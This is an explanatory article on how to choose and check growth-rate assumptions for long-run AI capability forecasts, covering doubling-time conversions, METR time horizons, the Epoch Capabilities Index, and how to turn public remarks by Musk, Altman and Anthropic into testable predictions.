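# Choosing growth-rate assumptions for long-run AI capability forecasts

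## Growth rates, doubling times and what they measure

Most long-run forecasts of AI capability take something measurable, such as the computing power used to train a model or the length of task a model can complete, and project it forward at an assumed yearly growth rate. The result depends mostly on that rate. A quantity that triples every year (3x growth) is multiplied by about 59,000 over ten years. At 5x per year it is multiplied by about 9.8 million, and at 10x per year by 10 billion. Two forecasts that start from the same value but assume 3x and 5x growth therefore differ by a factor of about 165 after ten years.

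### Converting between ways of stating growth

Part of the confusion is notation. The growth multiple is the factor by which a quantity grows in one year, and the doubling time is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Writing g for the growth multiple, the conversions are:

- Doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 / log g. At 5x per year this gives 5.2 months.
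- g = 2^(12 / doubling time in months). A 7-month doubling time gives about 3.3x per year.
- Percentage growth = (g − 1) × 100. Growth of 10x is a 900% increase, not 1,000%, because the original amount doesn't count as growth.
- OOMs per year = the base-10 logarithm of g. At 5x per year this gives 0.70.

| Growth multiple | Percentage growth | Doubling time | OOMs per year | Total after ten years |
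|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49x | 49% | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 54x |
| 2.5x | 150% | 9.1 months | 0.40 | 9,500x |
| 3x | 200% | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 59,000x |
| 3.3x | 228% | 7 months | 0.52 | 145,000x |
| 5x | 400% | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 9.8 million x |
| 10x | 900% | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 10 billion x |

When doubling times are short, small differences between them imply large differences in growth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives one trend's doubling time as around 5 months in the main text and about 4 months in a footnote, which also gives the growth rate as 7.6x per year. A 5-month doubling time is only 5.3x per year. Over three years, 7.6x per year compounds to roughly 440x and 5.3x to roughly 150x, so anyone borrowing a doubling time should look for the unrounded growth rate.

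*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price of running models, adjusted for quality, falls 71% a year. At that rate, the price halves in under seven months. After a year it is 29% of what it was, so a fixed sum buys 1/0.29, or about 3.4 times, as much. When prices fall this fast, a difference of a few percentage points matters a lot. A fixed sum buys 5 times as much after an 80% fall and 10 times as much after a 90% fall.

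Economists and modellers often prefer to express growth rates as natural logarithms, which are easy to mistake for multiples. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an improvement of 3.22x per year appears as "1.17 per year". Someone who took 1.17 for a multiple would assume 17% annual growth instead of 222%.

### The quantities that forecasts use

Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, is the most physical of the common measures. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows that training compute for frontier language models (the most advanced at any given time) has grown 5x per year since 2020.

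Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, through better algorithms, data and training methods. On Epoch AI's graph of capability against training compute, a better method shifts the curve to the left, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain. If training compute grew 5x in a year and software progress were 3x, effective compute would grow 15x. People who combine several sources of growth like to work in orders of magnitude (OOMs) because they can add them (0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 in this example).

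The definition assumes that the shift is the same size everywhere on the curve, which may not be true. Epoch AI cites an experiment comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's efficiency gain was 6.3x at 10^15 calculations and 26x at 3 × 10^16. When the gain varies like this, the value of "effective compute" depends on the scale at which the gain is measured.

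Two further measures involve money. Price-performance is the computing power that a fixed sum buys. For AI chips, it has grown about 1.49x per year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. The price of a fixed level of capability is what a user pays to get work of a given standard from the cheapest model that can do it. Its decline reflects cheaper hardware, better software and competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that this price fell 5x to 10x per year on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. The rate depends heavily on the level chosen, and Epoch AI found declines of between 9x and 900x per year across different performance milestones.

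None of these measures what models can do. For that, forecasters mostly use two scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers) into one number per model. Ho and colleagues, whose paper supplied the method, assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer fits C, D and α to all the known scores at once, so two models that never took the same test can still get comparable capability values, provided other models' scores link their tests. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which adds many internal benchmarks.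 According to the online reference entry *Epoch AI*, AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The other scale is the time horizon, from the research non-profit METR. It measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it completes with a given chance of success, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it.

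*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest took people about a second. One eight-hour task was to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. A geometric mean averages the logarithms, so one very slow attempt distorts it less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks instead. Each model tried each task about eight times, and every run counted as a pass or a fail.

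The last step is to fit a logistic curve of success against task length:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's human length, and h and β are parameters fitted to each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly success drops as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). For example, a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.86 has an 80% horizon of 120 × (1/4)^(1/0.86), or about 24 minutes, and should complete 23% of eight-hour tasks.

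Real models show a gap of that size. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the two grew at almost the same pace, doubling every 204 and 207 days. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, because it cancels when one horizon is divided by another. The horizons themselves are much less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

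Doing better on short tasks can also lower a model's measured horizon. When METR changed all the failures of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to account for those failures. Long horizons are also hard to measure because the suite has few long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

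A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people; models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. It doesn't cover all two-hour work, because the tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. Even within the suite, the 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

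### Why capability has no natural unit

Unlike calculations or dollars, capability has no natural zero and no agreed unit, so every scale for it depends on somebody's choice. Ho and colleagues show that their method predicts the same scores if the same amount is added to every capability and every difficulty, or if the whole scale is stretched and the slopes shrink to match. They therefore had to choose a zero, and they set it at the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande. For the public index, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

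The table below shows the effect for three OpenAI models. The first column of scores comes from Ho and colleagues. The ECI values and the results on OTIS Mock AIME, a competition-mathematics benchmark, come from Epoch AI. The last column converts the scores from Ho and colleagues into time horizons, using the formula they fitted.

| Model | Original score | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | Implied time horizon |
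|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.7 | 1% | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.5 | 38% | 23 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 149.6 | 91% | 3 hours |

GPT-5 scores 1.66 times as high as GPT-4 on the original scale but 1.19 times as high on the ECI, which uses the same method with a different zero. Neither ratio is meaningful, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, so it makes no sense to speak of "twice the ECI" or of percentage growth in ECI. Relative differences are more consistent. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is a little under half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on both scales.

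A time horizon can double, because minutes have a true zero. In that column, GPT-5's horizon is about 48 times GPT-4's. The same three models rise in two fairly even steps on the index, while their horizons multiply by six and then by eight. This pattern follows from the formula, which makes the *logarithm* of the horizon rise in a straight line with the score and fits the measured horizons well (R² = 0.85). Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or about 7x per year. One analyst could therefore report linear growth and another exponential growth without disagreeing about the models. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon before comparing it with ECI.

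The time horizon expresses AI capability in terms of how long tasks take people. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) credits it with giving forecasting a common measure for very different tasks, which the field had lacked. But human time is an imperfect guide to what is hard for AI. Models fail some simple spatial puzzles that a person solves in moments, and quickly finish other work that would take a person an extremely long time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the link between human time and difficulty for AI statistically on 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both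 are 10x increases. They do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that equal multiples need not be equal amounts of progress.

ECI points have a similar weakness. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the scale assumes an S-shaped curve, and a different curve would space the models somewhat differently.

### Matching the quantity to the question

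A growth rate is meaningful only if the quantity it describes is defined fairly exactly. "The price of AI" is too vague. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that prices fall 71% a year when capability is held constant. In the same data, the average price buyers paid fell only 17% a year, because many of them moved up to better models. Following the same model versions from week to week gives a fall of 14%, or a rise of about 11% if heavily used versions count for more. Time horizons similarly depend on the list of tasks used to measure them. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite, it acknowledged that the quantity it was estimating had changed slightly. A claim that AI gets "10 times better" every year is less precise than any of these measures because it doesn't specify a quantity.

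Which measure to use depends on the question the forecast must answer. A software firm might want to know when AI could take on projects that occupy a person for a month, or about 167 working hours. The time horizon suits this question, subject to the caveat about tidy, self-contained tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours in early 2026, so the horizon must grow 14-fold, which is 3.8 doublings. That takes until spring 2028 if each doubling takes 7 months, or until spring 2027 if each takes 4. ECI is more suitable for comparing models broadly or spotting a change of pace across many skills because it draws on far more tests, though its results are in points.

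An employer who wants to know when AI will become cheaper than human labour at tasks it can already do needs the price trend for a fixed level of capability. Someone budgeting for the best model available each year needs the trend in the cost of running frontier models. Gundlach and colleagues found that this cost rose 3x to 18x per year, over a period when the price of any given level of performance was falling.

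Some forecasts combine two rates. To estimate when smaller developers could afford to train a model as capable as today's best, a forecaster would multiply the rate of software progress by the rate of price-performance improvement. If software progress is assumed to be 3x per year and price-performance improves at the measured 1.49x, the cost falls about 4.5x per year. Matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost roughly $1.1 million in three years.

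## How a public remark about yearly progress differs from a formal prediction

Growth rates also turn up in interviews, talks and blog posts. Someone who builds AI remarks that it gets ten times better every year, and the number looks ready to go into a spreadsheet. It usually isn't, because a public remark comes without terms on which anyone could later judge it right or wrong. A formal prediction includes those terms. It has five parts:

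- a quantity, defined closely enough that two people measuring it would get the same answer
- a date on which to measure it
- a threshold that the quantity has to reach
- a probability that it will
- a way of settling the outcome, such as a named publication whose figure decides the matter

A formal prediction might read, "There is a 60% chance that the best ECI score on 31 December 2027 will be at least 14 points above the best score a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's website." Someone outside the field could check the outcome in a few minutes. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new results can shift old ones, and the prediction should therefore specify that both scores come from the version online on the closing date.

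Speakers often leave out the probability. "I think" might mean 55% or 95%, and if the event doesn't happen, the 95% prediction should count much more against the speaker. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a prediction of 55% scores 0.30 and one of 95% scores 0.90. A prediction of 50% scores 0.25 either way. One result proves little, but an average over dozens of predictions shows whether a person's stated probabilities are informative.

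Predictions about AI are particularly hard to settle because tests stop being useful over time. A prediction for 2028 that relies on a test from 2026 may end with no usable result, given the measurement problems that Kinniment and colleagues reported. A careful forecaster therefore names a second measure in advance.

### Musk's "10 times better per year"

In October 2024, Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, discussed the pace of AI by video link at a conference in Riyadh. As quoted in New Atlas's *Elon Musk*, he called it "a difficult thing to quantify exactly", then said he felt comfortable saying that AI was "getting 10 times better per year". He said that would make it 10,000 times better in four years, maybe "100,000 times".

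The 10,000x figure follows from growing 10x per year for four years. Reaching 100,000x in the same time requires about 17.8x per year, the fourth root of 100,000. Over ten years, 10x annual growth compounds to 10 billion and 17.8x to about 3.2 trillion, a difference of more than 300 times. Musk's "maybe" therefore covers a bigger gap than the one between assuming 3x and assuming 5x annual growth for a decade.

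The remark has a date, October 2028, and a rough threshold, but it doesn't specify a quantity to measure. At 10x per year, AI should have been 100 times better by October 2026, and nobody can say whether it was. One person might look for a hundredfold rise in the time horizon, and another for a 99% fall in the price of a fixed level of capability. Someone who prefers the ECI can't test the claim at all, because ratios between ECI scores aren't meaningful.

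Musk was more definite about other things in the same talk. He expected at least 10 billion humanoid robots by 2040, probably costing $20,000 to $25,000 each. People can count robots, so this claim would need little more than a probability and someone to count them to become a formal prediction. On AI risk, he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" but didn't say what would count as bad, or by when.

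Musk returned to the 10x figure on the *Moonshots* podcast, released in January 2026. According to the transcript on The Singju Post, he described "a 10x improvement per year type of thing" that would continue for "the foreseeable future". This time he gave reasons, saying he believed that algorithms alone, on the same computer, could yield two orders of magnitude more intelligence per gigabyte of a model's file size, and that computers were also getting better. The co-host Dave Blundin added that computers were getting bigger and budgets were growing, and Musk replied that this was why he thought progress runs at 10x. Fortune (2026) credited the point about budgets to Musk.

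Those reasons don't produce a rate of 10x per year. Musk didn't say how long developers would take to close the hundredfold gap, and the yearly rate depends on that time. Closing it in two years would mean a gain of 10x per year, while five years would mean 2.5x and ten years 1.6x. Closing the gap would also use up that source of growth, which fits badly with "the foreseeable future". Hardware and budgets do grow at yearly rates, but he gave no figure for either.

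The quantity is unclear here too. Intelligence per gigabyte measures how compact a model is, and a developer could compress today's best model to a hundredth of its size without making any model smarter. Multiplying the gains from better algorithms, better computers and bigger budgets gives something close to effective compute, which is an input to capability. The hosts also briefly lost track of the unit, with Peter Diamandis suggesting intelligence per gigawatt before Musk specified file size. Musk also described 10x as "Thousand percent", which strictly means 11x and over ten years compounds to 2.6 times as much as 10x would.

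Dates given in conversation can also be imprecise. Diamandis asked when Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would operate better than the best surgeons. Musk said three years, soon added a margin to make it four, and said that by five it would not even be close. These answers form a rough probability curve, with his confidence rising each year. He offered nothing like it for the 10x figure. The starting point for the three years also has to be inferred. Musk referred to 2026 as "next year", so he was apparently counting from late 2025, which gives late 2028. Fortune reported both a three-year deadline and the year 2030.

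### Altman's tenfold fall in cost

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also used a figure of 10x per year, but he specified what it measured. In *Three Observations*, an essay from February 2025, he wrote that the cost of "a given level of AI" falls about 10x per year. A forecaster could test this by choosing a level of capability and tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. But Altman gave no end date, probability or way of resolving the claim. He described the fall as already happening and discussed only what would follow if it continued.

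Altman's first observation was that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that view, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. A forecaster who read "10x cheaper" as "10x smarter" would therefore be contradicting the essay.

Altman's evidence was that the price per token fell about 150x between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. (A token is the unit of text, often a piece of a word, by which developers charge.) The yearly rate depends on the number of months between the two:

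yearly fall = 150^(12 / months)

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 16 months before July 2024, so the price drop in his example works out to about 43x per year. Counting 18 months instead gives 28x per year, and counting 14 gives 73x. His rule implies a much slower fall, only about 22x over the 16 months.

A 150x price drop is also hard to get from GPT-4o. OpenAI launched GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and launched GPT-4o 14 months later at $5 and $15. Those are falls of 6x and 4x, or between 3x and 5x a year. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024, cost $0.15 and $0.60. Those are falls of 200x and 100x from GPT-4's prices, which average 150x.

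The price per token can fall by more or less than the price of a fixed level of capability, because the two models being compared rarely have the same ability. If the newer model is better, the price per token understates the saving, and if it is weaker and cheaper, the price per token overstates it. Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same task, especially if they write out long reasoning before answering. If the price per token falls tenfold but the new model uses five times as many tokens per task, the cost per task only halves. Failures also raise the cost, since a user whose cheap model succeeds half the time pays for about two attempts per success.

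### Statements that bind a company

A company's statements about the rate of progress have consequences when its own rules depend on that rate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as a baseline, with two years' worth of progress in one year. For a quantity that grows 3x per year, double the pace means 9x per year, not 6x.

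Anthropic compares the current pace of progress both with the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without AI's help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly explain a substantial part of any doubling of the pace, and further acceleration must look likely. Anthropic notes in the policy that doubling the pace of progress differs from doubling researchers' productivity.

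In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga told investors in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) that Anthropic believed the work was not yet moving twice as fast. METR read a more detailed private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. Yet Anthropic had also written that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

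The public wording was consistent with the private figures, but it indicated only which side of the threshold the estimate fell on, so a reader could not have told 1.97 from 1.2. The estimate was 1.5% below the threshold, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. A probability, such as "we put the chance that we are above 2 at 40%" (an invented figure), would have been far more informative than "not yet". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

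Anthropic then changed its position in a series of securities filings. On 2 November 2026 it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It then published the system card (a technical and safety report) for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. By 10 November it had determined that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". This determination is compatible with the system card because it concerns the expected course of the company's research, while the system card's assessment concerns a single model.

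A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. But outsiders have a hard time checking an expectation. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the amount or timing of the acceleration. Some of the forecasts are also secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

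Anyone who quotes the phrase "twice as fast" should also state its baseline. The news agency AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. AI was already helping the company then, whereas Anthropic's policy compares progress with a world in which AI contributes little. Anthropic lists new versions of the policy taking effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026, so a prediction that the company will cross "its threshold" should name the version.

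The table applies the five-part test to these statements.

| Statement | Quantity | Date | Threshold | Probability | Way of settling it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, October 2024: AI gets 10 times better per year | "Better", with no measure | October 2028 | 10,000x, maybe 100,000x | None | None |
| Musk, October 2024: humanoid robots | Number of robots | 2040 | 10 billion | None | A count, but no named counter |
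| Musk, January 2026: 10x improvement per year | Unclear, perhaps intelligence per gigabyte | None | 10x each year | None | None |
| Altman, February 2025: AI gets cheaper | Cost of using a given level of AI | None | 10x fall every 12 months | None | None named, though public prices would serve |
| Anthropic, August 2026: not yet a factor of 2 | Pace of research with AI's help | Mid-2026 | 2x | None in public | Anthropic's estimate, which METR reviewed |
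| Anthropic, November 2026: threshold met | Expected pace of capability gains | None | 2x the baseline | None | Anthropic's own determination |

Altman's statement is easy to turn into a formal prediction because a forecaster only has to choose a capability level, a date and a source of prices. Musk's 10x remarks take more work because the forecaster has to decide what the 10x refers to.

### Puffery and forward-looking statements

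American courts draw a related line when shareholders sue over a company's hopeful statements that turned out badly. Judges call a statement puffery if it is so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it, and shareholders can't win damages over it. Forward-looking statements are more specific, and include revenue projections, product plans and the assumptions behind them. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives a company a "safe harbour" for such a statement if the company labels it as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make the result differ, or if the shareholders can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The safe harbour doesn't cover claims about present or past facts.

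*In re Cutera Securities Litigation*, a 2010 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, dealt with both a vague remark and a formal forecast. Shareholders sued Cutera, which made laser equipment for cosmetic treatments, after it lowered its revenue forecast for 2007. They objected to its description of its employee relations as good, which the court considered too vague to mislead investors. They also objected to the original revenue forecast, which was specific and turned out too high. The court held that the safe harbour covered this forecast because Cutera had labelled it as a forecast and attached real warnings.

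By that standard, "AI gets 10 times better every year" would probably be puffery in a company's report, while "our cost per task will fall 90% by December 2027" would be a forward-looking statement. The legal test is still looser than the forecaster's. A revenue forecast has a quantity, a date and a threshold, and can be checked against audited accounts, but the law doesn't require a probability. The court considered whether Cutera had misled investors, and a forecast can be badly wrong without misleading them.

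Anthropic's November wording is part prediction and part report. "May imminently meet" is about the future, whereas "have met" reports a decision already made, even though that decision rests on forecasts. The safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings, which is what Anthropic's prospectus is for, but courts apply a similar rule of their own to forecasts that come with specific warnings. Companies also have a legal reason to keep their warnings up to date, since describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened can be misleading. In October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened.

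### Rewriting the remark as three testable claims

To use Musk's remark, a forecaster has to turn it into claims that could turn out false. The procedure is short:

1. Find the exact words in a transcript or recording, including what came just before them.
2. List the quantities the speaker could have meant.
3. For each quantity, fix a starting value and a closing date t years later, and set the threshold at 10^t times the starting value.
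4. Name the source that will settle the claim, and a fallback.
5. Add a probability.

A later closing date makes it easier to distinguish between two growth rates but delays the result. If the real growth rate is 5x a year, a forecast of 10x a year will be too high by a factor of 2 after one year, 4 after two years and 16 after four. With a price list, one year may be enough to distinguish between the two rates, but a noisy measure takes longer. The claims below all start from 31 December 2026.

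| Reading of "10x per year" | Quantity | Date | Threshold | Settled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes longer tasks | 50% time horizon of the best public model | 31 December 2028 | 100 times its starting value | METR's estimates, or else a 33-point rise in the best ECI score |
| AI gets cheaper | Lowest cost of matching the starting date's best score on a fixed test | 31 December 2027 | One tenth of the starting cost | Rerunning the test at public prices |
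| AI gets more compact | File size of the smallest downloadable model that reaches a fixed score | 30 June 2028 | 1/32 of the starting size | Published files, and a rerun of the test |

The claim about longer tasks is the closest to what most listeners would understand by "better", and the hardest to settle. A model with a 12-hour horizon would have to reach 1,200 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work, and METR already considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The fallback is therefore to measure the gain in ECI points. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, or 33 points at the rate when the index launched, 5 points per doubling. That rate may have drifted since then, so the forecaster should fix the conversion in advance to avoid a dispute in 2028.

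The claim about cost restates Altman's version with the missing details added. Whoever settles it should count the cost of every token and every failed attempt, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many tokens. If matching the score costs $1,000 at the start, it must cost $100 or less a year later. The test should be hard enough that the best model at the start still gets many questions wrong, because a score near 100% doesn't separate good models from very good ones.

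File size as a measure of progress comes from Musk's own reasoning in 2026. Growth of 10x per year for eighteen months is 10^1.5, or about 32x, so a 1,600-gigabyte model would have to shrink to 50 gigabytes without losing ability. The claim can cover only models that anyone can download, since developers of closed models don't usually publish file sizes. It also can't hold for long, because Musk put the possible gain at 100x, and growth of 10x per year would reach that in two years.

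Effective compute arguably fits his whole argument better, since the argument combines algorithms, computers and budgets. But leading developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used to train a model, so a claim about effective compute would end in a dispute over estimates.

These are rival claims because one can come true while another fails. Competition between sellers could cut prices tenfold in a year when the best model hardly improves, or a developer could complete far longer tasks with a bigger model that is more expensive to run. A firm waiting for AI that can handle month-long projects should assign its probability to the claim about task length, and a fall in prices shouldn't raise that probability much. The forecaster chose the probabilities and thresholds, and Musk never agreed to any of them, so if the claim about cost comes true, that won't show that he predicted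 it.

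## Measuring how fast AI capability has grown

The thresholds in those claims all came from Musk's figure of 10x. A forecaster who wants a better-founded rate usually plots a measure of capability against the release dates of past models and finds the slope. This involves several choices, some of which change the answer a great deal. For example, the doubling times in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a post from January 2026, convert to growth rates for the time horizon of 3.6x to 17x per year.

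### Fitting a line to the time horizon

The simplest estimate uses two models. On METR's original 170 tasks, the horizon was 5.4 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 (March 2023) and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). That is a 54-fold rise, or 5.7 doublings, in 986 days, so the horizon doubled every 172 days on average. An error in either measurement directly changes the result, so analysts fit a line through many models instead.

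Anyone measuring the growth rate first has to decide which models to include. Developers release many small, cheap models that aren't meant to be the best, and including these would lower the trend line whenever there were a lot of them. METR and Epoch AI normally keep only the models that set a new record on release, which was 17 of the 33 on METR's original task set. This rule works less well when measurements are noisy, because a model is more likely to set a record if its score came out too high. The inflated record then excludes later models that are just as good.

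Epoch AI therefore repeated its analysis of recent trends with three other selections. One used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another used the best score available on each day, and the third drew straight lines between successive record scores, so that a busier release schedule wouldn't look like faster progress.

The next step is to take logarithms. A quantity that grows by the same multiple every year makes a steepening curve on an ordinary axis but a straight line on a logarithmic one, so the analyst fits

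log₂ h = a + b × t

where h is a model's time horizon and t is its release date in years. A computer picks the a and b that make the squared distances between the line and the points as small as possible in total. The slope b is the number of doublings per year, so the growth multiple is 2^b and the doubling time is 365/b days. The ECI needs no logarithm, so analysts fit the line to its points directly.

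Nguyen and Fithian stress that the horizon calculations don't use release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding about the models rather than a product of the method.

Finally, the analyst needs an interval, which METR calculates by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws tasks and test runs at random from its own data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the horizons and the slope each time. The spread of the slopes indicates how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the set. For models released since 2023, on the enlarged set of 228 tasks, METR found a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. That is growth of 6.9x per year, with a range of 4.8x to 10.7x. The true uncertainty is larger, because every repetition uses the same start date and the same rule for choosing models, and fits a straight line.

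### How much is the start date, and how much is the task set?

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3x per year. Ten months later, METR reported a doubling time of 131 days. The second figure covers a shorter period and comes from a different set of tasks. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and had remeasured 14 of the models. It published doubling times for both task sets, so readers can separate the effect of the shorter period from the effect of the new task set.

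| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6x per year) | 196 days (3.6x per year) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6x) | 131 days (6.9x) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10x) | 89 days (17x) |

(METR calls 196 days "7 months", though it is closer to six and a half.)

The effects of the start date and the task set are easiest to compare in doublings per year, which can be added, unlike multiples. The full period on the original tasks gives 1.87 doublings a year. Starting in 2023 raises this to 2.21, and also switching to the new tasks raises it to 2.79. By this measure, the new tasks account for a little over 60% of the difference between the two headline figures. For the fits that start in 2024, the start date accounts for about two-thirds of the difference.

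These shares depend on the order of the steps. Switching tasks first, while still starting in 2019, makes no difference, so the whole change would then be credited to the start date. This is partly because METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and used their old horizons in both fits.

The new tasks made the trend line steeper by lowering horizons at its early end and raising them at its recent end. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Repeating the two-model calculation with the new figures shortens the doubling time from 172 days to 151. METR thinks this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR also moved its tests to new software, which had much less effect.

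METR describes progress as "20% more rapid" on the new tasks. Strictly, the doubling time is 21% shorter, which means 26% more doublings per year. This raises annual growth from 4.6x to 6.9x, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 7.5 over five years.

Readers of METR's chart already disagreed about which start date to use before the new tasks arrived. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point. These correspond to growth of 3.3x, 3.9x and 6.5x a year.

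A recent start date is attractive because it leaves out models that developers built by older methods. The cost is precision. If n models come out at even intervals over T years, and typically lie a distance s from the line, then the standard error of the slope is approximately

s × √12 / (T × √n)

Halving the period halves T and usually n, so the error grows by a factor of about 2.8. METR gave intervals for its fits from 2019 and 2023 but none for those from 2024. In March 2026, it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, which is another reason not to rely on the exact figures.

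Anyone who tries several start dates and keeps the most striking result will get a growth rate that is too extreme. It is safer to choose the date for a reason unrelated to the growth rate, such as a known change in how developers train models, and to report the result for at least one other date.

### Why long horizons are hard to pin down

The most recent models influence a forecast the most, and their time horizons are the least certain. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less. The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the times across all 228 tasks are estimates.

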